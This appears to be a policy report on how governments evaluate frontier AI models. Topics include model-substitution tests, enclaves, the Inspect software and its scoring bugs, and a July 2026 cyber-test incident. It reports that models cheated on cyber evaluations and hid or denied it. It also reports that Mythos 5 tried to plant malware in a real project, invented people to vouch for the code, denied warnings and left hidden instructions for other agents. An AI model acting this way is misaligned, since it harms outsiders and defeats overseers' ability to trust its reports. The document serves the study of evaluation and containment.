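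A developer can turn off an outer filter for one customer by changing settings. Refusals are harder to turn off because training builds them into the model's weights. OpenAI therefore gave AISI and CAISI two checkpoints (saved versions of the model), one representative of the launch version and one with reduced refusals for cyber work. CAISI's experts used the first checkpoint and switched to the second when the first refused a request.

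This is a sensible arrangement, but the extra training that reduces refusals could also change the model's ability. A tester can check for this by running both checkpoints on tasks that neither refuses. If the scores are similar, the modified checkpoint is probably a fair substitute.

Tests of the safeguards need the opposite arrangement, with every filter set exactly as it will be for the public. After AISI found the jailbreak, OpenAI changed its safeguards and sent AISI a new version to test. A configuration issue in that version prevented AISI from verifying the final safeguards, including whether they blocked its own jailbreak. OpenAI says its launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its separate outside testing campaigns.

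### How a test through the developer's service can go wrong

The configuration issue looks like an ordinary mistake, and ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger danger to these tests than fraud. One such mistake is for the developer to serve testers a different version from the one it releases. Testers cannot tell from the product name which version they have. In May AISI tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. The rise from three successes to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck, but no model had finished "Cooling Tower" before. A government relying on the April result would have underestimated a model sold under the same name a month later.

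The simplest check is to record the version label on every answer and repeat some of the tasks on the public service after launch. That does not work for a model like Mythos Preview, which the public could not use. *KBF* (2026) describes a fingerprinting method that uses the limits of a model's knowledge to compare an official service with a reseller's. It caught all 155 substitutions tested, with no false alarms in 16 controls. The method could help CAISI confirm that a cloud company is passing on the real GPT-5.5, but it cannot show that OpenAI's own service is running the right model, because it uses that service as its reference.

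A developer may also change the model partway through a test, perhaps in a routine update. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect such changes by repeatedly requesting a single token and recording the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible tokens. A shift in the averages reveals a change as small as one step of further training, at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method works only if the service discloses these probabilities. In March 2025 OpenAI disclosed the top 20 and Anthropic disclosed none, according to *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025). A government tester could reasonably ask for these probabilities as a condition of the test.

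Degraded serving is harder to spot. Testers will find timeouts and truncated answers in their own logs, and rerunning tasks with known scores, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, will expose a serious fault. But these checks can miss rounding, which may change scores very little. When Cai and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with its 8-bit version, the two scored 78.2% and 77.8% on a broad knowledge test.

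The last problem is that the developer can read the test, including every reply from the simulated network. Testers rely on contracts and on promises not to keep logs, and they cannot check from outside whether a developer has kept those promises. Accidental training on the questions is as much a danger as cheating. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. To look for leaks, a tester can hold some tasks back and see whether later models do suspiciously worse on those than on the ones it has already sent.

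Using an anonymous account would not hide much from the developer. In April 2026 AISI described a test in which it put an open-source agent in one of its own sandboxes. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. If an agent can work this out from inside the sandbox, a developer reading the agent's traffic probably can too.

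### Testing whether two services run the same model

A two-sample test is a standard statistical method for checking whether two sets of samples come from the same source. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) adapts it to language models. The adapted test needs only the text that each service returns, so it works on closed models.

The tester sends the same prompts to both services, with the same settings, and collects several answers to each. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each a fragment of Wikipedia for the model to continue, with about ten answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer. The answers vary because models pick their words partly at random. The test therefore compares how similar the answers are within each service with how similar they are between the two:

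D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from service A to the same prompt, and y and y′ are two answers from service B. The function k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, and E is the average over all such pairs. The statistic D is a form of the maximum mean discrepancy.

Suppose two answers from service A match at 20 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from service B. If an answer from A and an answer from B also match at 20, then D = 20 + 20 − 40 = 0, and the services look identical. If they match at only 17, then D = 20 + 20 − 34 = 6.

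Some difference will appear by chance, so the tester needs to know how large a D chance alone could produce. One method is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two new groups, and calculate D again. The tester repeats this a thousand times and counts how often a random split gives a D at least as large as the real one. If that happens less than 5% of the time, the tester concludes that the services differ.

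With about ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical alteration about 77% of the time. The alterations included rounding the weights and adding a hidden watermark to the text. The test also detected small amounts of further training. It nearly always distinguished completely different models, but it distinguished some closely related Llama models only about three-quarters of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services offering Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each check cost less than a dollar.

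A government could use this in two ways. It could compare the service it tested before launch with the one the public gets afterwards, to check that they match. It could also compare a supposedly new model with the previous version, where finding no difference would be a cause for concern. The second comparison would probably catch a serving system that labels the old model's answers as the new one's.

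The test has serious blind spots, however:

- **Partial substitution.** Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a model and its 8-bit version. When 20% came from the 8-bit version, the test raised the alarm about as often as it would for an honest service.
- **Honest differences in serving.** Two companies can run identical weights with different software and get measurably different text. A tester who loosens the threshold to allow for this loses sensitivity. TokenRhythm Technologies, in *API-TAIL* (2026), found that a version of the test adjusted in this way had no power to detect 10% substitution with 200 requests.
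- **Recognised prompts.** A developer that knows which requests are part of the check can send those to the right model and everything else to another.
- **Shared faults.** If both services run the same wrong model, they will match perfectly.

TokenRhythm's own method did much better, detecting 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But it scores each answer with a local copy of the claimed model, so a government could not use it on GPT-5.5 without the weights. Mathematical proofs that the right computation took place would be stronger than any statistical test. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a more practical version that is designed for language models and keeps the weights secret, but like other proof systems it would need the developer's cooperation.

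### Protected hardware

An enclave is an isolated part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how enclaves protect data even from a compromised operating system. They are attractive for testing because a developer could load its weights and a government its test questions without either being able to read the other's.

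Each side needs proof of what the enclave is running before it sends anything. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to sign messages, and publishes certificates that let anyone verify the signatures. As the enclave starts, it computes a checksum of each layer of software, and the chip signs the checksums. Both parties compare them with the checksums of the software they agreed to, a step called attestation. They then approve each other's code, upload the weights and the questions through encrypted channels, and receive the results. Either party may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can use only approved functions that send nothing out.

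AISI took part in an early trial in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops the software for such arrangements. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it as a small-scale pilot in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The model was GPT-2, which was already public, and the test data was a five-row sample of a biology dataset. The whole procedure took 28 minutes, including just over one minute of computing, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

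CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined on the same subject in March 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study how to run evaluations when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential, including for national security reasons. NIST expects the work to inform voluntary standards, and gives effects on the workforce and productivity as examples of what to measure. NIST does not appear to have announced a completed test under the agreement.

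Google DeepMind has gone further by letting outside organisations test a Gemini Flash Lite model against confidential questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the tests on 27 August 2026. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran one test with unreleased questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own questions about harmful content. Neither tester could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

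This pilot was an advance on the 2024 trial because both sides had something to lose. But the testers still had to trust Google a good deal. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them. In this pilot Google was both the developer and the cloud provider, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Some of Google's code was too difficult to convert into a form that outsiders could inspect, and AVERI accepted this. A government could remove much of this dependence on Google by using another company's cloud, as the 2024 trial did, or its own machines.

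Speed is a minor obstacle. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of about 3% in total output on a busy server, although the loss was 15% with a single user. Size is a bigger obstacle. The Gemini test ran on one Nvidia H100 chip, but the largest models need many working together. Traffic between chips could leak information about the model, which Trask and colleagues listed as an unsolved problem. Researchers also keep finding flaws in enclave hardware, so *Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype on Amazon's cloud, includes a way to withdraw trust from a compromised enclave.

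A test like AISI's would be even harder. The pilot put written questions to the model, but a cyber agent has to exchange thousands of messages with a simulated network. That network would also have to run inside the enclave, or the enclave would need a tightly controlled connection to it. Elicitation would also suffer if the developer had to approve each new piece of test code. The think tank Pour Demain has proposed enclaves that let testers examine and adjust a model's internal signals without seeing the weights. Tinfoil (2026), whose enclave service Pour Demain used for a demonstration, reports that this kind of work added 33–38% overhead.

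### Testing on the developer's premises

A government could instead send its staff to the company. They could watch engineers load the model and compare its checksum with that of the copy running on the servers the public uses. They could also retrain the model or study its internal signals without the weights leaving the building. This would address the wrong-version problem well but do little to keep the government's tasks secret, since they would run on the company's machines.

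Outsiders sometimes get this kind of access. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for particular high-stakes tests, but that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. Such ties could compromise a tester's independence. AISI has had something close to this access in a different area, when it tried to defeat the internal monitors that frontier companies use to watch their own systems. No government appears to have published a full test of dangerous capabilities carried out at a developer's site.

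### Moving the weights to a government facility

A government that held the weights of a closed model could do everything CAISI did with GLM-5.2, and could also use classified tasks if its machines were cleared for them. Legal powers to demand access, such as the European Commission's, do not by themselves determine where the weights would be stored.

Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights to keep a benchmark secret, but closed models have entered government facilities for other reasons. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that the US National Nuclear Security Administration had tested Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal sensitive nuclear information. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists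 to use. A standing arrangement to hand over each new frontier model for general testing is still a proposal.

Developers' main objection is that the weights could be stolen. Producing them takes an enormous investment, and anyone who copies them can run the model indefinitely without the developer being able to monitor or withdraw it. Every additional site gives thieves another target, and a facility known to hold several companies' best models would be especially attractive. The objection is strongest for models like Mythos Preview, which its developer has withheld from the public because of its capabilities.

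One reply is to limit outgoing bandwidth, since model weights are large and test results are small. Anthropic has discussed doing this for servers that hold unencrypted weights. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would take about three months to copy over a connection limited to one megabit per second, while the same connection could carry roughly 30,000 tokens of text every second. A classified facility can go further and have no outside connection. Neither measure stops an insider from walking out with a disk, so the facility would also need encrypted storage and strict control of who enters.

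Another reply is that developers already run their models in cloud companies' data centres, so they accept some risk outside their own buildings when the business reason is good enough. This is fair, but it better supports keeping the weights at one or two very secure sites than giving a copy to every government that asks. The government could also delete the weights after each test, but it would have to ask for them again to repeat the test.

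Who hosts the weights probably matters most. AISI had a serious incident of its own in July 2026, when its test agents acted against real people and organisations outside the test. On 1 October it published an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained. A nuclear weapons laboratory, which already guards secrets of comparable value, would find it much easier to persuade a developer to hand over its weights.

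## The UK institute's testing software

AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024, and several governments and private evaluators now use it. Sharing the software makes it cheaper to start testing, but a single fault in Inspect could skew all of their results.

### An agent task in Inspect

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into a badly secured server. The tester starts with a dataset, which in UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation is typically a table with an input and a target for each task. The input gives the server's address and asks the model to find the flag. The target is the flag, which the tester doesn't give to the model.

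The solver takes the model from the input to a final answer. The simplest solver sends the input once and keeps the reply. A break-in takes many steps, so the tester would choose an agent solver, Inspect's version of a scaffold. UK AISI says testers can write their own, use a built-in one, or use a commercial coding agent such as Claude Code or Codex CLI.

An agent solver comes with tools such as a command line, a text editor and web search. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and passes the model's commands into it.

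UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* recommends deciding three things separately when setting up a sandbox: which tools the model may use, how strongly to protect the host computer, and how much of the network the model can reach. Docker containers, which are light and quick to start, are enough for simple tasks. Kubernetes manages many containers at once and suits larger simulated networks. For high-risk tests, AISI uses Proxmox, which runs full virtual machines that separate the model more strongly from the host.

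When the agent finishes, the scorer compares its answer with the target, or passes an open-ended answer to a grading model. Inspect then averages the scores and writes everything to a log.

A tester can run the same test on another model by changing one setting. That setting can point to a developer's API or to weights on the tester's own computers, so a body like CAISI can test a Chinese open-weight model and an American closed model on identical tasks.

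### What a second party can check from the log

An outsider can't check a score of 40% from the number alone. An Inspect log contains each task's input, target, output and score, plus the solvers, model settings, token usage and any errors. UK AISI's *Log Files* explains that Inspect also keeps the raw text of the first few exchanges with each model, or of all of them if the tester asks. For most major providers, it records an ID for each request, so a tester who suspects a serving fault can point the developer to the exact request.

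Every log has the same structure, so a second institute can open one in its own copy of Inspect and read what the agent did. It can also score the saved answers again with a different scorer, which takes very little computing because the tested model doesn't have to run again. If it has access to the model, it can repeat the test with the recorded settings. *Inspect Evals*, a public library of ready-made tests, already asks anyone who finds a faulty test to upload logs that demonstrate the problem.

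When a tester corrects a score through Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the old value with the editor's name and reason. This helps with honest mistakes but gives little protection against tampering, because the original tester owns the file and could change it by other means. Publishing a checksum of the log on the day of the test would make later changes detectable. Logs from dangerous-capability tests contain private tasks and working attacks, so a second party checking them would usually have to be another government.

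The recording can have gaps. On 28 October 2026 the maintainers fixed a fault that let agents' commands bypass the transcript, according to UK AISI's *Changelog*, the public list of changes to Inspect. Until the same release, a stranger's log also carried some risk, because editing it or recalculating its results could load files named in the log. Repeating a test from a log still runs code named in it, and AISI advises doing this only with logs from a trusted source.

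### The Engineering Playbook

A team that installs Inspect still needs a place to run untrusted code, a way to manage its accounts with model developers, and chips. AISI says that every team attempting serious evaluation builds this supporting infrastructure from scratch and that few write down how. On 18 June 2026 it published its own methods, which *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides into five layers.

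| Layer | Problem | AISI's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Results are hard to repeat or compare across developers | Inspect and its library of tests |
| Isolate | Agents run code that nobody has checked | Sandboxes matched to the risk of the test |
| Connect | Many researchers call many companies' models, at a cost that is hard to track | A shared gateway that records calls and controls spending |
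| Run | Researchers need a machine, data and chips before they can start | A common research platform |
| Scale | The largest open-weight models do not fit on ordinary machines | Inference on a supercomputer |

Connect also affects the quality of the evidence. An institute that routes every request through its own gateway has a record of what it sent, when, and to which model, so it doesn't have to ask the developer for one.

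AISI presents the playbook as a way for other organisations to build "their own AISI". This seems realistic for the first three layers, because most of the work is in the software and its set-up. The Run and Scale layers also need machines and staff to maintain them, which a guide can't provide. AISI has released the code for only some layers, and says users can adopt individual parts without the rest.

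### Why testers need to read transcripts

UK AISI usually reports the share of tasks that an agent solved. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that this figure can hide why an agent failed or how it succeeded. An agent may fail because of a broken tool or a refusal, or succeed by a route that the test's designers never intended. The transcript would show which, but a round of testing produces thousands of transcripts, each dozens of pages long.

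AISI therefore worked with Meridian Labs, a group founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, on a tool called Scout. Users write a scanner, which is a check that Scout runs on every transcript. One scanner might search for the word "password", while another might ask a language model whether a fault in the test environment stopped the agent from finishing. UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends reading some transcripts by hand first, then checking the scanner against human judgements before trusting its counts. Scout can also read transcripts from other testing software, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, so an evaluator can use it without adopting Inspect.

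In October 2026 AISI added Transect, which helps a reader follow a long agent run, pick out the parts that deserve attention and check an interpretation against the original text. It has also released optstop, which ends a test once further runs would add little.

Scanning transcripts with a language model can reduce a tester's independence. If the model is closed, the tester sends its transcripts, including private tasks, to the model's developer. A tester with enough chips could avoid this by scanning with an open-weight model on its own machines.

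### Cheating in cyber tests

In July 2026 AISI published results from a scan for cheating in its cyber tests. It defined cheating as any shortcut that broke a task's rules or went outside the task's scope. The tasks require hacking, so an agent may attack the target server, for instance, but attacking the computer that runs the test counts as cheating.

Every model AISI checked had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from AISI's charts. They ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI thinks differences in training matter a good deal.

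Common methods included searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the testing software for the answer. In one case, AISI's setup mistake had made a task impossible to solve honestly, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems.

These rates measure attempted cheating and are little guide to how far it raised scores. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. It writes in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated the results it reports. That is reassuring, but reviewers can rule out only the cheating they recognise. The automated monitor also misses some cases, so the true rates of attempts are probably higher.

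CAISI's figures are more useful for judging the effect on scores, because they count successful cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, searched the centre's past transcripts for solutions that models had reached by cheating. These made up at least 0.3% of attempts on Cybench, a public set of cyber tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, models looked up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of attempts and disabled checks in 0.2%. Cheating at the rates found on either benchmark would have little effect on scores.

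The rate was much higher on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known security flaws. In at least 4.8% of attempts, the model got credit for crashing the server instead of exploiting the flaw. If a model scored 30% on such a test and 4.8 points came from crashes, the score would overstate its actual success rate of about 25% by about a fifth.

When asked about their conduct, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not reveal the cheating either. Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, The Decoder reports, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

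Somebody therefore has to check what the agent did, which takes time. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an independent group that tests frontier models. A government with a few weeks before a release may have to choose between testing more tasks and reading the transcripts it already has. It should probably read the transcripts, at least for any task where success would change its view of the risk.

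### Adoption and joint testing

By June 2026 Inspect's library held more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and more than 240 people had contributed to the main program. The American centre, CAISI, runs its tests on Inspect. It also used Inspect to build its own transcript reviewer, according to its paper *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. AISI helped CAISI and the private evaluators METR and Apollo Research to adopt its sandboxes.

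METR and Apollo Research both gave up working software of their own. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo said it expected AISI to add features that would take Apollo months to build, including secure sandboxes. It had also found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used other software. The drawbacks it expected were less control over design decisions, slower delivery of the features it wanted, and new bugs during the move. Apollo switched after a three-month trial.

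Apollo's reasons apply even more strongly to a small public institute. It can install Inspect, pick tests from the library and spend its limited staff time on questions specific to its country, such as whether a model's safeguards work in a local language.

Smaller bodies can contribute through the national institutes' joint tests. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first, a trial on a single model led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024. The third, in July 2025, tested agents. Participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK examined leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

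Not every participant had to run every test. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports that Australia drew on outside researchers at places such as the Gradient Institute and CSIRO's Data61. This division of work is practical only if countries can run and read each other's tests without rewriting them, which a common format allows.

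The institutes held the joint exercise to align their methods. Aligned methods make results easier to compare, but they also make it more likely that every institute repeats the same mistake. A joint exercise is therefore good training for a small institute, but much weaker as independent confirmation of a result.

Free software also doesn't give governments access or legal power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places with no frontier developer of their own. It reports that almost none of the evaluation bodies there had the power to act on their findings, and that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to have their models evaluated.

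### How one fault could mislead several institutes

If two institutes use the same scorer and the scorer has a bug, their results will agree and both will be wrong. The agreement may even make them more confident. Inspect's maintainers fixed several faults of this type in three weeks of autumn 2026, as UK AISI records:

- **16 September.** The multiple-choice scorer had marked right answers wrong when the model wrote the letter in bold, in brackets or in mathematical notation.
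- **25 September.** A scorer that measures the overlap between two texts had miscounted repeated words, so some scores were too high and others too low.
- **29 September.** Under one setting, Inspect could use the wrong model as grader when a tester ran a single task on several models.
- **6 October.** Two scorers had given full marks whenever the correct answer was empty after Inspect had tidied the text.

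The first fault could distort a comparison between models. If two models each answered 80% of questions correctly, but one put its answer letter in bold a tenth of the time, that model would score 72%. Every institute using the same version of Inspect would conclude that it was weaker.

There appears to be no documented case of a fault in Inspect biasing several institutes' published results. CAISI ran GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test, on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 before the September fix and reproduced both developers' published scores. The fault is therefore unlikely to have lowered those models' scores much, even if CAISI used the affected scorer. Tests scored by checking for a flag don't use the multiple-choice scorer.

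A case from lm_eval, a different shared program, shows how large such an error can be. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes a run of 1,000 school mathematics problems on a small Qwen model. The program's strict scoring rule rejected 617 answers, but the study's own checker found that 336 of them were correct. The model had put a dollar sign before the number, which the rule did not accept. A more flexible rule in the same program raised the accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same answers. Two laboratories that both used the strict rule would have agreed on a score less than half that of the flexible rule.

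Smaller errors may not invite suspicion the way one that large does. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, examined 57 evaluation programs and more than 16,000 problems their users had reported. Scoring errors made up only 8.3% of the problems, but a fault in evaluation software often shows up as a small change in a score, where ordinary software might crash. Only 8.8% of the programs could alert users when scores fell between runs.

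The public library's checks are also fairly loose. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, who maintain it with AISI funding, require a new test to come within 5% of published results (*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, 2025). To save money, contributors often run only part of the test. Suppose the true score is 70%, the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the contributor runs 100 questions. A correct version would fall outside the tolerance by chance about a quarter of the time, and a version with a fault that lowered the score by 5 points would pass about half the time. The maintainers also warn that a central library could spread errors and create "evaluation monocultures".

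A weak default scaffold would cause a similar problem by making every user underestimate the same models. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested for this by comparing models' time horizons under different scaffolds. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Opus 4.5 did as well in one of METR's standard scaffolds, a simple loop of action and result, as in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for its own models. GPT-5 did at least as well in METR's other standard scaffold as in OpenAI's Codex. General-purpose scaffolds therefore don't seem to have seriously handicapped those two models on software tasks, but this may not hold for newer models or long cyberattacks.

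Sharing software makes bugs easier to find. With hundreds of contributors and many more users, someone is likely to notice a wrong score, and the fix is then available to everyone. In a program used by only one institute, the same bug might go unnoticed for years. But fixes also mean that two institutes may be running different versions. Inspect's maintainers released 24 versions between 16 September and 31 October, so a published result should state which version produced it.

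### Private tasks and second implementations

Private tasks keep test answers out of training data and stop agents from finding the solutions online, as CAISI found them doing with public cyber challenges. Two institutes that write tasks separately are also unlikely to make the same mistake in the wording or the answers. They can still run their private tasks on Inspect, but any errors in the shared scorers and scaffolds would then affect both sets.

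However, private tasks are hard to share. Abbas and colleagues found no standard way to run a model on someone else's private test set without risking a leak, and called for a trusted central protocol.

To catch faults in the software, an institute needs a separate program that runs the same tasks. When METR moved from Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, to Inspect, it ran the same tasks on both and published the results in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

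| Model | Time horizon on Vivaria (minutes) | Time horizon on Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

The margins of error are wide, but when METR compared scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. METR thinks its Vivaria scaffold brought out slightly more of their ability. On a newer set of tasks the gap almost disappeared, with o3 at 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. The comparison therefore gives no sign of a large fault in either program. It also shows that changing the software can change some models' scores without affecting others, which nobody could have seen from Inspect's results alone. By moving to Inspect, METR gave up a routine second measurement.

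With a small test set, comparing two implementations reveals only large faults. Suppose an institute runs each task once on each program, and the results differ on 20% of tasks through chance alone. The standard error of the average difference is s/√N, where N is the number of tasks and s is the standard deviation of the differences, here about 0.45. AISI's set of short cyber challenges has 70 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Only a fault that moved the score by roughly 11 points would stand out clearly. Detecting a 5-point fault would take about 320 tasks, or several attempts at each task.

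Scoring the same logs with an independently written scorer avoids this problem, because the model's answers don't change and every disagreement comes from the scorers. It is also far cheaper, so institutes could reasonably do it for every important result. They would still need occasional runs on separate software to find faults in the scaffold, tools or sandbox, since those change what the model does.

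## The July 2026 incident during a UK cyber test

A public body that runs agents on its own machines has to protect outsiders while a test is running. Good software and private tasks make the test's results easier to trust, but they don't provide this protection. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing for hacking skill acted against people and organisations that had no part in the test.

### The ten runs

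AISI was comparing a new simulated network with one it already used. It ran seven models on the two networks, 122 times in all, inside virtual machines in its own research environment. It gave the agents access to the open internet, as was standard in its cyber tests, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters, which would have hidden part of the models' ability.

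AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July, from 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real open-source software project. According to Willison (2026), a software developer who reproduced parts of AISI's technical report, the episode lasted more than 34 hours, and the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its task. The agent invented people to vouch for the code, and when someone warned publicly that it was malware, the agent denied it. In related actions, it sent harmful files to real people and left hidden instructions for other AI systems.

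A maintainer of the project refused the code. A suspicious member of the public ran it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to it. AISI found no resulting harm, though it wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. No agent broke out of its sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems, but this offers limited reassurance because an agent with open internet access does not need to break out.

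If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to this behaviour, a split as uneven as nine runs to one would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But that calculation assumes the runs were independent, and some were not. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A few of the nine runs may therefore have resulted from a single earlier one.

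This kind of contact also makes ordinary capability scores less reliable. Ten attempts at a network count as ten separate measurements only if the agents can't pass each other hints. Poor containment can therefore spoil a test's results even when it affects nobody outside the test.

### Why it happened

AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. A week before it discovered the incident, it had published findings that gave it fresh reason to do so, showing that models' cheating in cyber tests included attacks on systems other than the target.

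AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. Its security team noticed the problem when general monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. An agent using only ordinary connections might have continued for longer.

Some task prompts also contained mistakes, which in a number of runs led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge without breaking the rules. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

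AISI had not told the agents what they must not do online. Telling them would have been easy, but it might not have worked on the model that mattered most. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers reran models from partway through Anthropic's own earlier incidents and changed the evidence the models saw. When the researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 barely changed its behaviour when they made it clearer that the targets were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

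Outside opinion on AISI's set-up was divided. Willison was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions and thought attacks on real targets were "entirely unsurprising" with the filters off as well. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, but said purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Willison has the better case on the network, because AISI used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to restrict access here and chose not to.

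### What a public tester takes on

The filters that AISI had switched off also help to contain a model during a cyber test. Anthropic studied three of its own incidents in depth and found that the filters on Fable 5, its publicly available model, would have blocked all three. A government that asks for an unfiltered model therefore needs to replace that protection with its own.

AISI staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. Later that day the institute cut off all users' access to the tested models and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. AISI then worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the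 users it had approached. The response was fast, but detection was weak, since the first of the actions had taken place three days before the alert.

Few public testers could have managed even this. AISI has a security team of its own and a national cyber agency to call on. A small institute can install Inspect for nothing and start testing agents within weeks, but it would still need someone to watch the network at three in the morning, with the authority to stop a test. *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance published on the Australian government's cyber security site in November 2026, lists much of the work. Testers should:

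- work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access
- give it only limited permissions, with short-lived credentials that they can revoke
- rehearse an emergency shutdown
- plan their response to an incident.

The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It is aimed mainly at the senior leaders who authorise such tests. This seems right, because AISI's most important mistake was a decision about acceptable risk.

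Liability is less settled. AISI chose the task, opened the network and turned off the filters, while Anthropic trained the model that tried to deceive people. Ciaran Martin, the NCSC's founding chief executive, told Scientific American that clearer civil liability might help address failures in testing, and that people must take responsibility for agents because people create them and give them tasks. A public tester should probably expect much of the blame for an accident, since it will usually have removed the protections itself.

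A tester with weak containment could also lose its access to models. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. This is a reasonable precaution after the incident, but if Anthropic applies it to governments, it will be judging whether they are fit to test its own models.

### The reforms and the later investigation

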